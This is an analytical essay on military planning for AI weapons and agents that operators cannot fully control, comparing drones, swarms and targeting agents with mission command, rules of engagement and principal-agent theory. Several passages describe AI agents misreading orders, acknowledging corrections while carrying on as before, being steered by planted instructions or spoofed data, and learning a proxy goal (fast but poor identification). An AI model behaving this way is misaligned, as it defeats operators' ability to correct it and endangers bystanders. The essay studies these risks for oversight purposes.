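# Military planning for AI systems that operators cannot fully control

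## What it means for a military AI system to be only partly controllable

Partial control of a military AI system means that operators can influence the system and sometimes stop it, but cannot reliably predict, direct or correct everything it does. Partial control predates AI. Guns designed in the 1970s to protect warships from incoming missiles already fire without waiting for an order. AI has made the condition much more common. Software now flies fighter aircraft in tests, steers drones that have lost their radio link and ranks possible targets for headquarters. Military planners therefore have to write orders for machines that may act unexpectedly when nobody can reach them.

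In an invented case with illustrative numbers, forty armed patrol drones guard a strait. They run the same software, and each flies one sortie a day for 30 days, which makes 1,200 sorties. If the radio link to shore fails for part of one sortie in twenty, there will be 60 sorties that month when nobody ashore can see what the drone sees or tell it to stop until the link returns. A speedboat doing 40 knots covers about 3.7 kilometres in a three-minute outage, so the scene may have changed considerably by the time the operator sees it again.

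Before launching a drone, the planner must set its fallback state and its authorised scope, because nobody can set them afterwards. The fallback state is the predefined safe behaviour that the drone adopts when it loses contact or its operators lose control. For example, if the link drops while the drone is following an unidentified boat, it can fire, keep following or turn for home. If the planner hasn't chosen one of these, the drone follows the software's default, which is a guess by a programmer who has never seen the strait where the drone is operating. The authorised scope is the set of tasks, targets, places and tools that the drone has permission to act on. Both are there to prevent an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack.

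### Command, control and delegation

A commander can lose control of a force while keeping command of it. Command is the lawful authority to direct forces, with responsibility for what they do. Control is the practical ability to see what a force is doing and to change it. When the link to a drone fails for some minutes, the commander loses control but keeps command, so the officer who sent the drone out is still responsible for what it hits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current American policy on AI in national security, describes the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which leaves no place in it for a program.

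A commander can still delegate a stated class of decisions to a machine, as to a lieutenant. In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus argued that delegation is what people really worry about when they argue over "autonomy", a word he said might cover anything from a thermostat to an advanced robot.

The Pentagon uses "autonomous" more narrowly. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as databases and messaging. A weapon either meets the Pentagon's definition or doesn't,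 but operators can have varying degrees of control over a system, and a lack of full control can be as serious a problem in an agent that fires no weapons as in a missile.

### What NSPM-11 means by "controllable"

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. Among other requirements, the memorandum says AI systems must be controllable and steerable. It defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and take corrective action where needed, and steerability as the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

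A system that often behaves unpredictably can still be controllable in this sense, provided its operators notice problems and can correct them. Prediction matters more for two related qualities, reliability (performing as required under given conditions) and robustness (maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended conditions). A system can have one of these qualities without being controllable. For example, a missile that consistently hits the kind of ship it was designed to hit, but that nobody can recall, is reliable but not controllable after launch.

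The definition also sets no time limit for correction. In an office, correcting a mistake a week later can still work, but over the strait the order must reach the drone before it fires. Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 15 to decide what to do and 2 to get the order to the drone (these figures are again illustrative). Correction then takes 25 seconds, which is too slow to stop a drone that fires 20 seconds after locking on, even with a perfect link. When the link is down, getting the order to the drone takes as long as the outage lasts instead of 2 seconds.

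Monitoring, the other half of the definition, is also not guaranteed. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a system cannot yet be called controllable in the White House's sense if the officials working on it do not know whether it will be continuously monitored.

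### Why control gives out

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed failures that could lead to unintended engagements, including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. These causes still apply, though the use of language models and commercial suppliers has since added others.

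Lost communications are the most familiar cause of partial control, largely because of Russian jamming in Ukraine. Ukrainian firms sell modules that guide a drone through the last stretch of its attack when electronic warfare cuts the link. One maker, TAF Drones, advertises precise targeting even when the target is moving, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Once the link is lost, operators can no longer monitor or correct the drone. An enemy that jams the link also decides when a remotely piloted drone becomes autonomous.

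A weapon's speed can limit operators' control even without jamming or AI. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, the ship-defence guns mentioned above, don't use AI. Once a crew member activates the gun, it searches for, tracks and shoots at anything whose angle of approach and speed fall within limits that operators have set. As Schraagen notes, it will destroy a friendly target that falls within those limits. People watch the gun in real time and can physically disable it, but that ability is of very little use when a single missile is seconds away. The crew exercises control mainly by setting the limits and deciding whether to switch the gun on.

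An engineer can read the Phalanx's rules, but a trained model may contain nothing readable to inspect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the developers of the most advanced AI models cannot interpret the models' internal mechanisms. Evaluators instead give a model selected inputs and observe its outputs, which can miss failures that appear only after deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026. An agent that keeps a memory adds a further difficulty, because it is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if nobody has updated it.

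The same problem arises in air combat. In a test, the German firm Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Gripen-E fighter against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, in effect trial and error in simulation, and Helsing claims it can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. Nobody wrote down the manoeuvres it learned, so there is no list of them to check. Helsing kept a person on board to supervise, a safeguard that the patrol drones over the strait do not have.

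An AI agent that takes orders in ordinary language can misread them, unlike a drone that flies from waypoint to waypoint. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) describes how such an agent may reinterpret an order at each step of its reasoning, so that its understanding drifts away from what the operator meant. For example, it might take "keep unidentified boats out of the channel" to mean warn them, block them or shoot at them. The agent may also acknowledge a correction and replan, but end up doing much the same as before. Sahoo derives these failures from what agents are technically able to do and does not document them in military operations, so they are good candidates for testing but not evidence of what has happened.

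Enemies can exploit the same weakness. Besides jamming, Sahoo lists planted intelligence, spoofed sensors and text that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The system then receives a genuine order, but the enemy has shaped how it interprets that order. This is harder to spot than a lost link because the system keeps reporting that all is well. If someone feeds false position reports into the strait's traffic picture, a ferry can appear as a warship both on the screens ashore and in the drones' software, so an operator who compares the two will find that they agree.

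The remaining cause is commercial. A vendor that runs or updates a model may be able to change it or switch it off in the middle of a campaign. The White House requires contract clauses or other measures to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that forces depend on. Poor relations between the Pentagon and AI firms in 2026 make the risk more than theoretical. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms vendors must accept for their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. By October, Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*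 (2026).

A contract clause provides a remedy in court, which is too slow to help during a 30-day patrol. Where the software runs matters more. Palantir's Titan, a truck that carries AI targeting software, works without access to the cloud, so it can keep running if a vendor's remote server becomes unavailable. Its users may still depend on the vendor for updates.

### Four systems compared

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "military AI" as one thing, because a criticism that is fair for one system often does not apply to another. The causes above support this argument. The table's ratings are judgements based on how each kind of system works, and nobody has measured them.

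| Cause | Homing munition | Drone that has lost its link | Swarm | AI agent preparing target options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Often no link after launch, by design | The main cause | Strong: links to the operator and between drones can both fail | Weak: it works inside a headquarters |
| Machine speed | Strong in the last seconds | Strong in the last seconds | Strong: the drones react to one another | Moderate: options can arrive faster than staff can check them |
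| Behaviour that inspection does not reveal | Weak with scripted rules, stronger with trained image recognition | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Misread instructions | Very weak: it takes settings, not sentences | Weak, unless it takes orders in plain language | Depends on how it takes orders | Strong |
| Enemy interference | Decoys | Jamming and decoys | Jamming, and one deceived drone can mislead others | False reports and planted text |
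| Changes by the vendor | Weak once the weapon is in stock | Possible between sorties | Possible between sorties, and one update reaches every drone | Strong if the vendor hosts the model |

A homing munition is the least controllable of the four after launch and usually the easiest to plan for. Operators of the Brimstone anti-tank missile or the LRASM anti-ship missile set the parameters beforehand, and the flight is short. Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy are harder to plan for because they circle over an area looking for a class of target, such as enemy radars, whereas the user of a guided munition must know the specific target. Image recognition adds to the difficulty. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make only 9.25 hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison is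 a little unfair, because a model learns more from varied still images than from consecutive frames of film. But they are still right that a planner cannot tell from the number of frames which vehicles the missile will confuse.

Like the munition, a drone that loses its link is beyond its operators' control, but for longer. Because a pilot was controlling it until the link failed, its planners must decide how much of the pilot's authority passes to the software at that point, and for how long.

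Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so problems can spread between them. Sahoo describes a possible cascade in which one compromised machine behaves oddly, its neighbours treat it as a threat and turn defensive, and their behaviour then looks odd to the rest, even though each reaction is sensible on its own. Wood and colleagues also ask what an armed drone does when it loses the swarm or the swarm's leader. The forty patrol drones could fail together even without forming a swarm or exchanging messages, because they share software. If one misidentifies a boat, the others are likely to misidentify it too.

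Most of the causes apply to the targeting agent, although it does not fire weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Older software already does part of this work. Israel's Lavender assigns people risk scores based on phone records, social media links and changes of address, and its Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mostly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says that a person must always approve a lethal strike.

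On a plain reading of Directive 3000.09, software of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, which would close this gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a new framework, and says that people already confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and "agentic" systems. Planners do not have to wait for this debate to be settled, because however the directive classifies it, software that can mislead a commander about whom to attack needs a defined scope and a fallback state.

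### What a person in the loop can change

Human control is usually described by the person's position relative to the decision loop. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, a person *on* the loop can watch and override, and a person *out* of the loop can neither approve nor override an action in time. These labels don't specify how much the person in each position can change what the system does.

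In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that by the time software seeks approval for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little to choose from. To illustrate with invented numbers, the software in the strait might track 30 vessels, dismiss 27 as harmless, rank the other three, send the nearest drone after the top one and request the operator's approval for an attack. She is in the loop and can refuse, but she cannot question the 27 dismissals because she never sees them, and the drone has already left the spot from which it could have watched the second boat. A sailor who set the Phalanx's speed limits that morning, and who approves no individual shot, may have more say over what the gun destroys than she has over what the drone attacks. Richard and colleagues write that nobody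 can assume human oversight "from the mere presence of an operator". That holds even when the operator is neither tired nor overloaded.

Annett and Giordano want commanders to build their intent for an operation into the software in advance, as constraints and weightings that shape every later choice. Moving the human decision earlier makes sense, since people have the most control before launch. But this remedy relies on the software to carry out the encoded intent faithfully, and misread instructions are one reason control is only partial. Schraagen's idea of "bounded autonomy", in which people set the limits within which a machine acts, works well for the Phalanx because a sensor can measure speed and angle. An intent such as "keep the strait open" is harder to encode, and Annett and Giordano report no trial in which a system has followed such an intent.

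## How doctrine plans for people who act on their own judgment

Since the nineteenth century, armies have given people orders like "Keep the strait open," which are hard to encode in software. Under this method, called mission command, the commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means. It works only with a lot of support, including rules about who may open fire, years of shared training, inspections and courts-martial.

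### Mission command

Prussian officers developed mission command because generals could not reach their subordinates in time. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, reformers wanted a way to command large armies spread over long distances. A rider might deliver an order hours after the situation had changed, and the officer on the spot often knew more about the battle than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. He thought that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and could not finish his own. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

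This history comes from the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), except for the date of Jena, which the manual gives as 1809. The manual replaced one from 2012 and appears to be the latest edition. Its seven principles are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

Competence, trust and shared understanding have to exist before the operation starts. A commander judges how competent subordinates are and delegates accordingly. Subordinates have to trust that the commander will back them if a reasonable decision turns out badly. Shared understanding means that the commander and subordinates see the problem the same way, though they may disagree about how to solve it.

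The commander's intent is a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Mission orders give each subordinate a result to achieve and the reason for it, but not the method. Risk acceptance means that commanders reduce hazards where possible, then proceed knowing that some of their subordinates' decisions will be wrong.

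The principle of disciplined initiative deals with lost communications. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They then ask whether a change of course would serve the commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. If there is time, they contact the commander and recommend what to do. If they can't get through, or the opportunity is about to pass, the U.S. Army requires them to act and report when they can. Its 1941 field manual warned that inaction would bring harsher censure than an error of judgment.

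A commander can also check beforehand that a subordinate has understood the intent. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later with a plan, and added that he would keep the Confederates too busy to send troops elsewhere. Grant could see from this that Sherman understood the purpose as well as the task.

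### What an order to a patrol boat contains

Suppose that crewed boats did the patrol drones' job in the strait, with radios that fail just as often (the figures are still illustrative). A mission order to one captain might divide up like this:

| Part of the order | What the captain receives |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Merchant ships keep using the strait, and the patrol does not start a wider fight |
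| Task | Patrol the northern channel from 0600 to 1800 and identify every boat that comes within two miles of a tanker |
| Limits | Stay out of the neighbouring state's waters; fire only in self-defence or on order |
| Freedom of action | Choose the route, the speed, which boat to approach first, and whether to warn it, shadow it or block its way |

Suppose the radio fails, and the captain sees speedboats harassing a tanker in the southern channel. Her task keeps her in the north, but the purpose of the patrol is to protect merchant ships, and nobody is threatening the ones near her. Under mission command she should go south and report it once the radio works again. If the speedboats then retreat into the neighbour's waters, she has to stop at the line, because the purpose can justify departing from her task but not exceeding her limits.

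The U.S. Army illustrates initiative with the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut telephone lines and blocked roads, and some German reports overestimated their strength tenfold. The Army chose this example because it ended well, but an officer who is free to act quickly can also make a bad decision quickly. According to *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017), George Custer was exercising mission command when he led his men to destruction at the Little Bighorn.

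### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom a unit may use force. They have political as well as military purposes. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), they should keep American forces from pushing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. Commanders can also use them to grant or withhold particular weapons and tactics, or to remind a unit how limited its mission is. Troops abroad on a training exercise, for example, may be allowed to use force only in self-defence.

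Commanders can set strict rules of engagement without closely controlling crews. In Operation Southern Watch, when American aircraft patrolled southern Iraq, commanders placed many restrictions on attacking Iraqi air defences but interfered very little in how crews flew their missions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*. The same manual advises commanders against rules so tight that crews wait for approval when they should act. Once a commander publishes the rules, however, everyone must follow them.

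Under the standing rules of engagement that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issue for American forces, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Planners still have to settle who counts as "self", so that commanders know before a mission whether they may fire to protect another unit. The Army's air-defence manual *ATP 3-01.8* includes other forces in the vicinity. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, says that self-defence may or may not cover others and that special instructions normally settle the question.

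Air-defence units also work under a weapons control status, which has three levels of permission to fire. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it. *Weapons tight* lets them fire at targets they have identified as hostile. *Weapons free* lets them fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The table applies the definitions in *ATP 3-01.8* to four kinds of aircraft.

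| Status | Identified as friendly | Unidentified, no sign of attack | Identified as hostile | Attacking the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Fire only on order | Fire only on order | Fire |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Do not fire, unless ordered | Fire | Fire |
| Weapons free | Do not fire | Fire | Fire | Fire |

*Tight* and *free* differ in who faces more risk when captains cannot tell whether an aircraft is hostile. Suppose 200 unidentified aircraft come within range of the patrol boats in a month, and two of them are attackers. Under weapons free, the captains are allowed to shoot at the 198 harmless aircraft. Under weapons tight, those 198 are much safer, but the two attackers can come closer before a captain identifies them or recognises their intent.

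Commanders choose between these risks by weighing how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The since-replaced 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the American joint manual on air and missile defence, accepted that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, might have to settle for less certain identification. Defenders might then shoot down more friendly aircraft, but they would let fewer enemy missiles through. The same reasoning favours weapons tight or weapons hold in peacetime over a strait full of airliners.

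Even under weapons hold, a crew can shoot down a harmless aircraft if it misjudges the aircraft's identity or intent. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were defending the ship against a fighter.

When a unit loses contact with everyone else, doctrine gives its commander full responsibility for its weapons. The rules in force when communications failed normally stay in force until contact is restored, but changes that headquarters had already scheduled still take effect. If a unit is at weapons free when its radio fails at eleven o'clock, and headquarters had scheduled a change to weapons tight for noon, the unit goes to weapons tight at noon. Planners can therefore set a permission to expire in advance, even if they can't reach the unit when the time comes.

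While the link works, a higher headquarters can intervene in a single engagement, whatever the status. *Hold fire* is an emergency order to stop firing, and the crew must also divert or destroy any missile already in flight if the equipment allows it. *Cease fire* tells the crew to stop firing but keep tracking, and lets missiles in flight continue. If a headquarters realises after launch that the target is an airliner, it needs to order *hold fire*, because under *cease fire* the missile may still hit the airliner.

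### What makes delegation to people tolerable

Commanders tolerate being responsible for other people's decisions because they can choose, shape, watch and punish those people, and each of these methods makes up for some of the weaknesses of the others.

Selection removes many unsuitable people before they have much authority. An American naval officer usually serves for more than 15 years before commanding a destroyer, and by then several superiors will have written reports on her judgment. However, Hill and Niemi observe that military brilliance is rare and that most officers are neither remarkably good nor bad. A commander should therefore expect subordinates given the same intent to understand it and act on it differently.

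Training makes commanders and subordinates more alike. The U.S. Army wants commanders to use mission orders in exercises, where mistakes do little harm, and to intervene only to prevent a serious problem. The subordinate learns to solve problems alone, and the commander learns how the subordinate is likely to act. An admiral who has watched a captain through ten exercises can predict reasonably well how she will react to an emergency that neither of them has seen before.

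The Army sees few quick ways to build this kind of trust. But in large-scale combat it expects to regroup its units often and quickly, so commanders will sometimes lead people they have never met. They have to assume a basic level of competence until they learn otherwise. Shared schooling, doctrine and professional language make that assumption reasonable.

Under mission command, commanders still have a duty to check on subordinates and redirect them where necessary, and they keep some decisions for themselves. How closely they check depends on the task. The Army controls an air assault tightly while helicopters are landing, because small errors in timing can ruin it. It loosens control for a pursuit, where local commanders have to exploit chances nobody could have planned for.

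Under military law, a court-martial can imprison someone for disobedience or dereliction of duty. A superior can also end an officer's career without a trial by removing the officer from command. Fear of punishment can make people timid, so the Army tells commanders to tolerate good-faith mistakes in training.

A subordinate also has a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, but that presumption does not cover an order to commit a crime. At My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers were killing Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors. His crew covered him while he got the survivors out. Lieutenant William Calley later argued that he had been following orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder. The duty to refuse is a valuable safeguard because it can stop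 a commander as well as a subordinate, but it is unreliable. At My Lai, hundreds of villagers had died, and most of the soldiers present had not tried to stop the killing.

### When superiors monitor and subordinates shirk

The political scientist Peter Feaver explained in *Armed Servants* (2003) why superiors sometimes watch closely and sometimes don't. He adapted principal-agent theory, which economists use to study cases where one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work is hard to observe. Feaver's principals are civilian leaders and his agents are the armed forces. The agents can "work", which means doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk", which means following their own preferences. A general can shirk actively, by delaying a policy he dislikes, leaking information to undermine it, or exaggerating its cost.

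In simplified form, an agent shirks when

g > p × s

where *g* is what the agent gains by doing things his own way, *p* is the chance that the principal finds out and punishes him, and *s* is how much the punishment would hurt. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a boat captain gains 10 by skipping the dull half of his patrol, and punishment would cost him 50. With light monitoring and a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the expected cost is only 5, so he skips it. If closer monitoring raises the chance to 40 per cent, the expected cost is 20 and he does the whole patrol.

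The principal also has to decide whether monitoring is worthwhile. If each skipped patrol does 30 units of damage and watching the captain uses up 12, it is. If watching him takes 40, the principal does better to tolerate some shirking. Monitoring also gains the principal little when principal and agent want the same thing, because *g* is then close to zero.

These terms are useful for sorting the tools of delegation. Selection and shared training mostly reduce *g*, by producing officers who want what their superiors want. Inspection raises *p*, and courts-martial raise *s*. An armed force that is weak in one of these tools can partly compensate with the others. When the radio fails, *p* falls until contact is restored, and the captain's good behaviour depends on what he wants and what he expects to happen when he gets home.

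Feaver concluded that American civilians monitored the armed forces closely during the Cold War and that the forces mostly did what civilians wanted. In the 1990s civilians still monitored closely, but he found more shirking, which he attributed to a wider gap in preferences and weaker expectations of punishment. His theory concerns presidents and generals, so applying it to an admiral and a boat captain is an extension. It also explains disobedience better than error. The crew of the *Vincennes* were not shirking when they misread their screens, and a harsher penalty would not have prevented the mistake.

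### Close control in practice

Feaver's reasoning suggests that superiors will watch more when watching gets easier, and satellites and drones have made it very easy. In the first six months of the war in Afghanistan, live pictures let senior officers far from the fighting follow and try to direct it. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, whom the U.S. Air Force quotes at length in its doctrine, wrote that leaders often intervened in tactical matters "simply because they could". So many people had to approve targets that fast-moving ones sometimes escaped.

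Soldiers have noticed the difference between what their army teaches and what it does. General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the US Army's training and doctrine, said that many of them found mission command "confusing or insincere", Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported. Students at the Army War College blamed too much bureaucracy at home bases, according to its online journal, War Room. An officer who needs several signatures to run a training day gets little practice acting independently. Neither source measures how common the problem is, but Townsend, as the head of training and doctrine, had little reason to exaggerate it.

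The Army responded partly by rewriting the manual. Before 2019, the Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems, so officers could use the term while meaning ordinary command and control. The new edition used it only for the philosophy. Many of the revisions listed in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* are changes of name, which will not stop senior officers from constantly checking on their subordinates. Townsend and his colleagues made a more promising proposal, urging commanders to practise mission command every day, at home as well as in the field.

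Hill and Niemi question whether close control is always a fault. They argue that mission command suited the Prussians because their communications were poor, and that armies should not assume it is always right. A Macedonian phalanx worked only because nobody in it made independent decisions. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it. High strategic risk and a small number of operations favour central control, while a need for fast decisions, poor communications and a large number of operations favour delegation.

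This is a better guide than a general preference for central control or delegation, but it can be hard to apply. In the strait, one shot could start a war, which favours central control. But the captain may also have under a minute to decide and no working radio, which favours delegation. The graded permissions help manage this conflict by letting headquarters decide in advance who may shoot at what and leave everything else to the captain.

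### Partner forces

Delegation is harder when the subordinate belongs to another country. An allied captain may be as skilful as an American one, but she takes orders from a government with its own aims. The U.S. Army tells its commanders to expect most operations to be multinational and to plan for national caveats, the restrictions that governments place on how others may use their forces. Planners can at least know about these caveats in advance. In Afghanistan, NATO planners knew that Germany kept most of its troops in the north and could plan around that.

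Hidden aims are a bigger problem. In Feaver's terms, a partner may gain a lot by going its own way, while the outside power sees little and has few ways to punish it. *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (2018), by Stephen Biddle, Julia Macdonald and Ryan Baker, applies principal-agent theory to American training of foreign armies. It concludes that small training missions usually achieve little, largely because the partner's leaders want different things from their army than Washington does. For example, a ruler who fears a coup may prefer loyal officers to capable ones.

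An outside power can miss a lot about a force it has trained. In late 2014, after years of American training and the Iraqi army's collapse at Mosul that June, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi announced that investigators had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" on the payroll. Some did not exist, others never turned up, and officers took the pay. A planner who counted on those soldiers would have misjudged the force's size as well as its loyalty.

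Planners can send a partner force liaison officers, agree common procedures with it, and make fuel, intelligence or money depend on its conduct. They can also give it tasks on which both sides agree. Suppose a partner navy in the strait wants to stop piracy but also has an old quarrel with the neighbouring state. Planners could sensibly have its boats escort tankers in the channel farthest from the neighbour's waters, but would be unwise to let the crews decide which of the neighbour's boats look threatening. A threat to withdraw support works only if the partner believes it, and a partner that knows it is indispensable may not believe the threat.

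### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces need both obedience and restraint more than any other force does. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in an earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two requirements conflict because almost anything that makes unauthorised use harder also adds a way for a valid order to fail.

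The American solution separates the authority to fire from the physical ability to do so. The president has the authority but no launch button. He identifies himself with a code, and his order passes down to the missile crews, who may not fire without it. Two officers in an underground launch centre check the message against codes in a locked safe, and both then have to turn their keys. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both, and normally a second launch centre must also send its command. A single officer therefore can't start a war, whether out of disloyalty or by misreading a message.

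The United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons partly because allied forces might use them without authorization. By around 1960 it had stationed nuclear weapons with allied units in Europe, and in some places very few American guards stood between an allied crew and a bomb. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for these weapons, so that a crew that seized a bomb would still need a code to arm it. The United States then no longer had to rely on an ally's intentions or on its own guards to prevent unauthorized use.

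Locking weapons with codes makes it less certain that they will always work when ordered. If an enemy destroys the headquarters that holds the codes, obedient crews may have working weapons that they can't use. President Eisenhower had taken the opposite approach by authorising certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This made retaliation more certain, but it also allowed more people to decide whether to use the weapons.

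Britain still leans towards delegation in its missile submarines, which must stay hidden and may be out of contact when a war begins. Their crews can fire without a code from shore. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Several people must act together to launch, which protects against one rogue officer. No lock would stop a crew that agreed to fire without orders, so Britain relies on selection, training and discipline to prevent this.

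## Where AI systems resemble independent subordinates and where they do not

A patrol drone that loses its link, like a submarine captain out of contact, has to act on earlier instructions. Armed forces use selection, training and discipline to keep the captain within those instructions, and planners can adapt some of these methods for the drone. Other methods work only on someone who has a career to lose, a conscience, or opinions that differ from their colleagues'.

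### Intent and purpose

A captain can usually work out what an admiral meant from a few sentences because they share years of training. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, noted that some of a commander's guidance is hard to program. He preferred a person's spoken reply or body language to a blinking green light on a machine. A captain's questions may show that she has misunderstood an order, which a light that only confirms receipt cannot do.

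Language models have narrowed the gap between AI systems and independent subordinates. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, as Davidovic notes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. Older software could look for the hostage only if someone had programmed that goal in advance. An agent built on a language model could compare the camera feeds and pick out the truck where three cameras had caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

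An agent built on a language model carries out a broad order by splitting it into smaller goals. If ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might watch the area, identify threats and coordinate interceptors, and it might reorder these goals when a new radar track appears. A staff officer does much the same. However, the agent also decides when to ask a person for help. Even if programmers have written rules about when it must ask, the language model interprets those rules.

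A subordinate can understand a commander's purpose without sharing it. The boat captain who skipped the dull half of his patrol knew exactly what the admiral wanted. A drone doesn't get bored or homesick, so it has no such reason to shirk, but its developers may have trained it toward a goal that only roughly matches the commander's purpose. If they reward it for identifying boats quickly, it may learn to identify them quickly but badly, leaving the tankers no safer than they would be with a disloyal captain.

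### Punishment and refusal

The threat of a court-martial does not deter a drone. In Feaver's terms, a drone loses nothing when it is punished, so a higher chance of detection does not change its behaviour. Monitoring helps only because people can use what they find to correct the software or ground the drone.

Punishment still works on the people who choose, build and deploy these systems. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler compares them to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew causes a collision. The U.S. Navy holds her responsible anyway, because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. The same rule gives an admiral good reason to be careful with drones.

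Software can refuse some unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened or angry soldier. If programmers have marked a hospital as off limits, a drone won't attack it out of revenge. Filler acknowledges this argument but replies that consistency is not morality, since a machine that feels no anger also has no notion of mercy. Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter at My Lai because he could see that a crime was taking place, and he didn't need anyone to have described the scene to him in advance. A drone's prohibitions apply only to cases its programmers foresaw or its training happened to include.

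A commander who wants to commit a crime also needs help from fewer people if he uses drones instead of crewed boats. He may need only one technician to change a setting, whereas any of the forty captains of crewed boats might refuse his order or report him.

### Explanation and deception

People are often bad at explaining what they did under fire. Filler argues that software can do better because it can record the information it used and the options it rejected. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result.

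A record is also less useful when the software's mistakes make no sense to people. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a study in which image-recognition networks identified pictures as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though the pictures looked to people like static or wavy lines. An admiral can plan for a tired lookout who may mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat at dusk, but she has no similar sense of when a network will fail.

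The captain can also say she isn't sure. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of machines. Developers can make software report a confidence score, but the networks in Scharre's example gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Memory makes an agent even harder to assess. Davidovic imagines an agent that rated an area as low risk six hours ago, then raises its rating because a new radar pattern resembles one that preceded an ambush. An operator who sees only the current radar picture can't easily tell whether the agent used information she didn't have or made a mistake.

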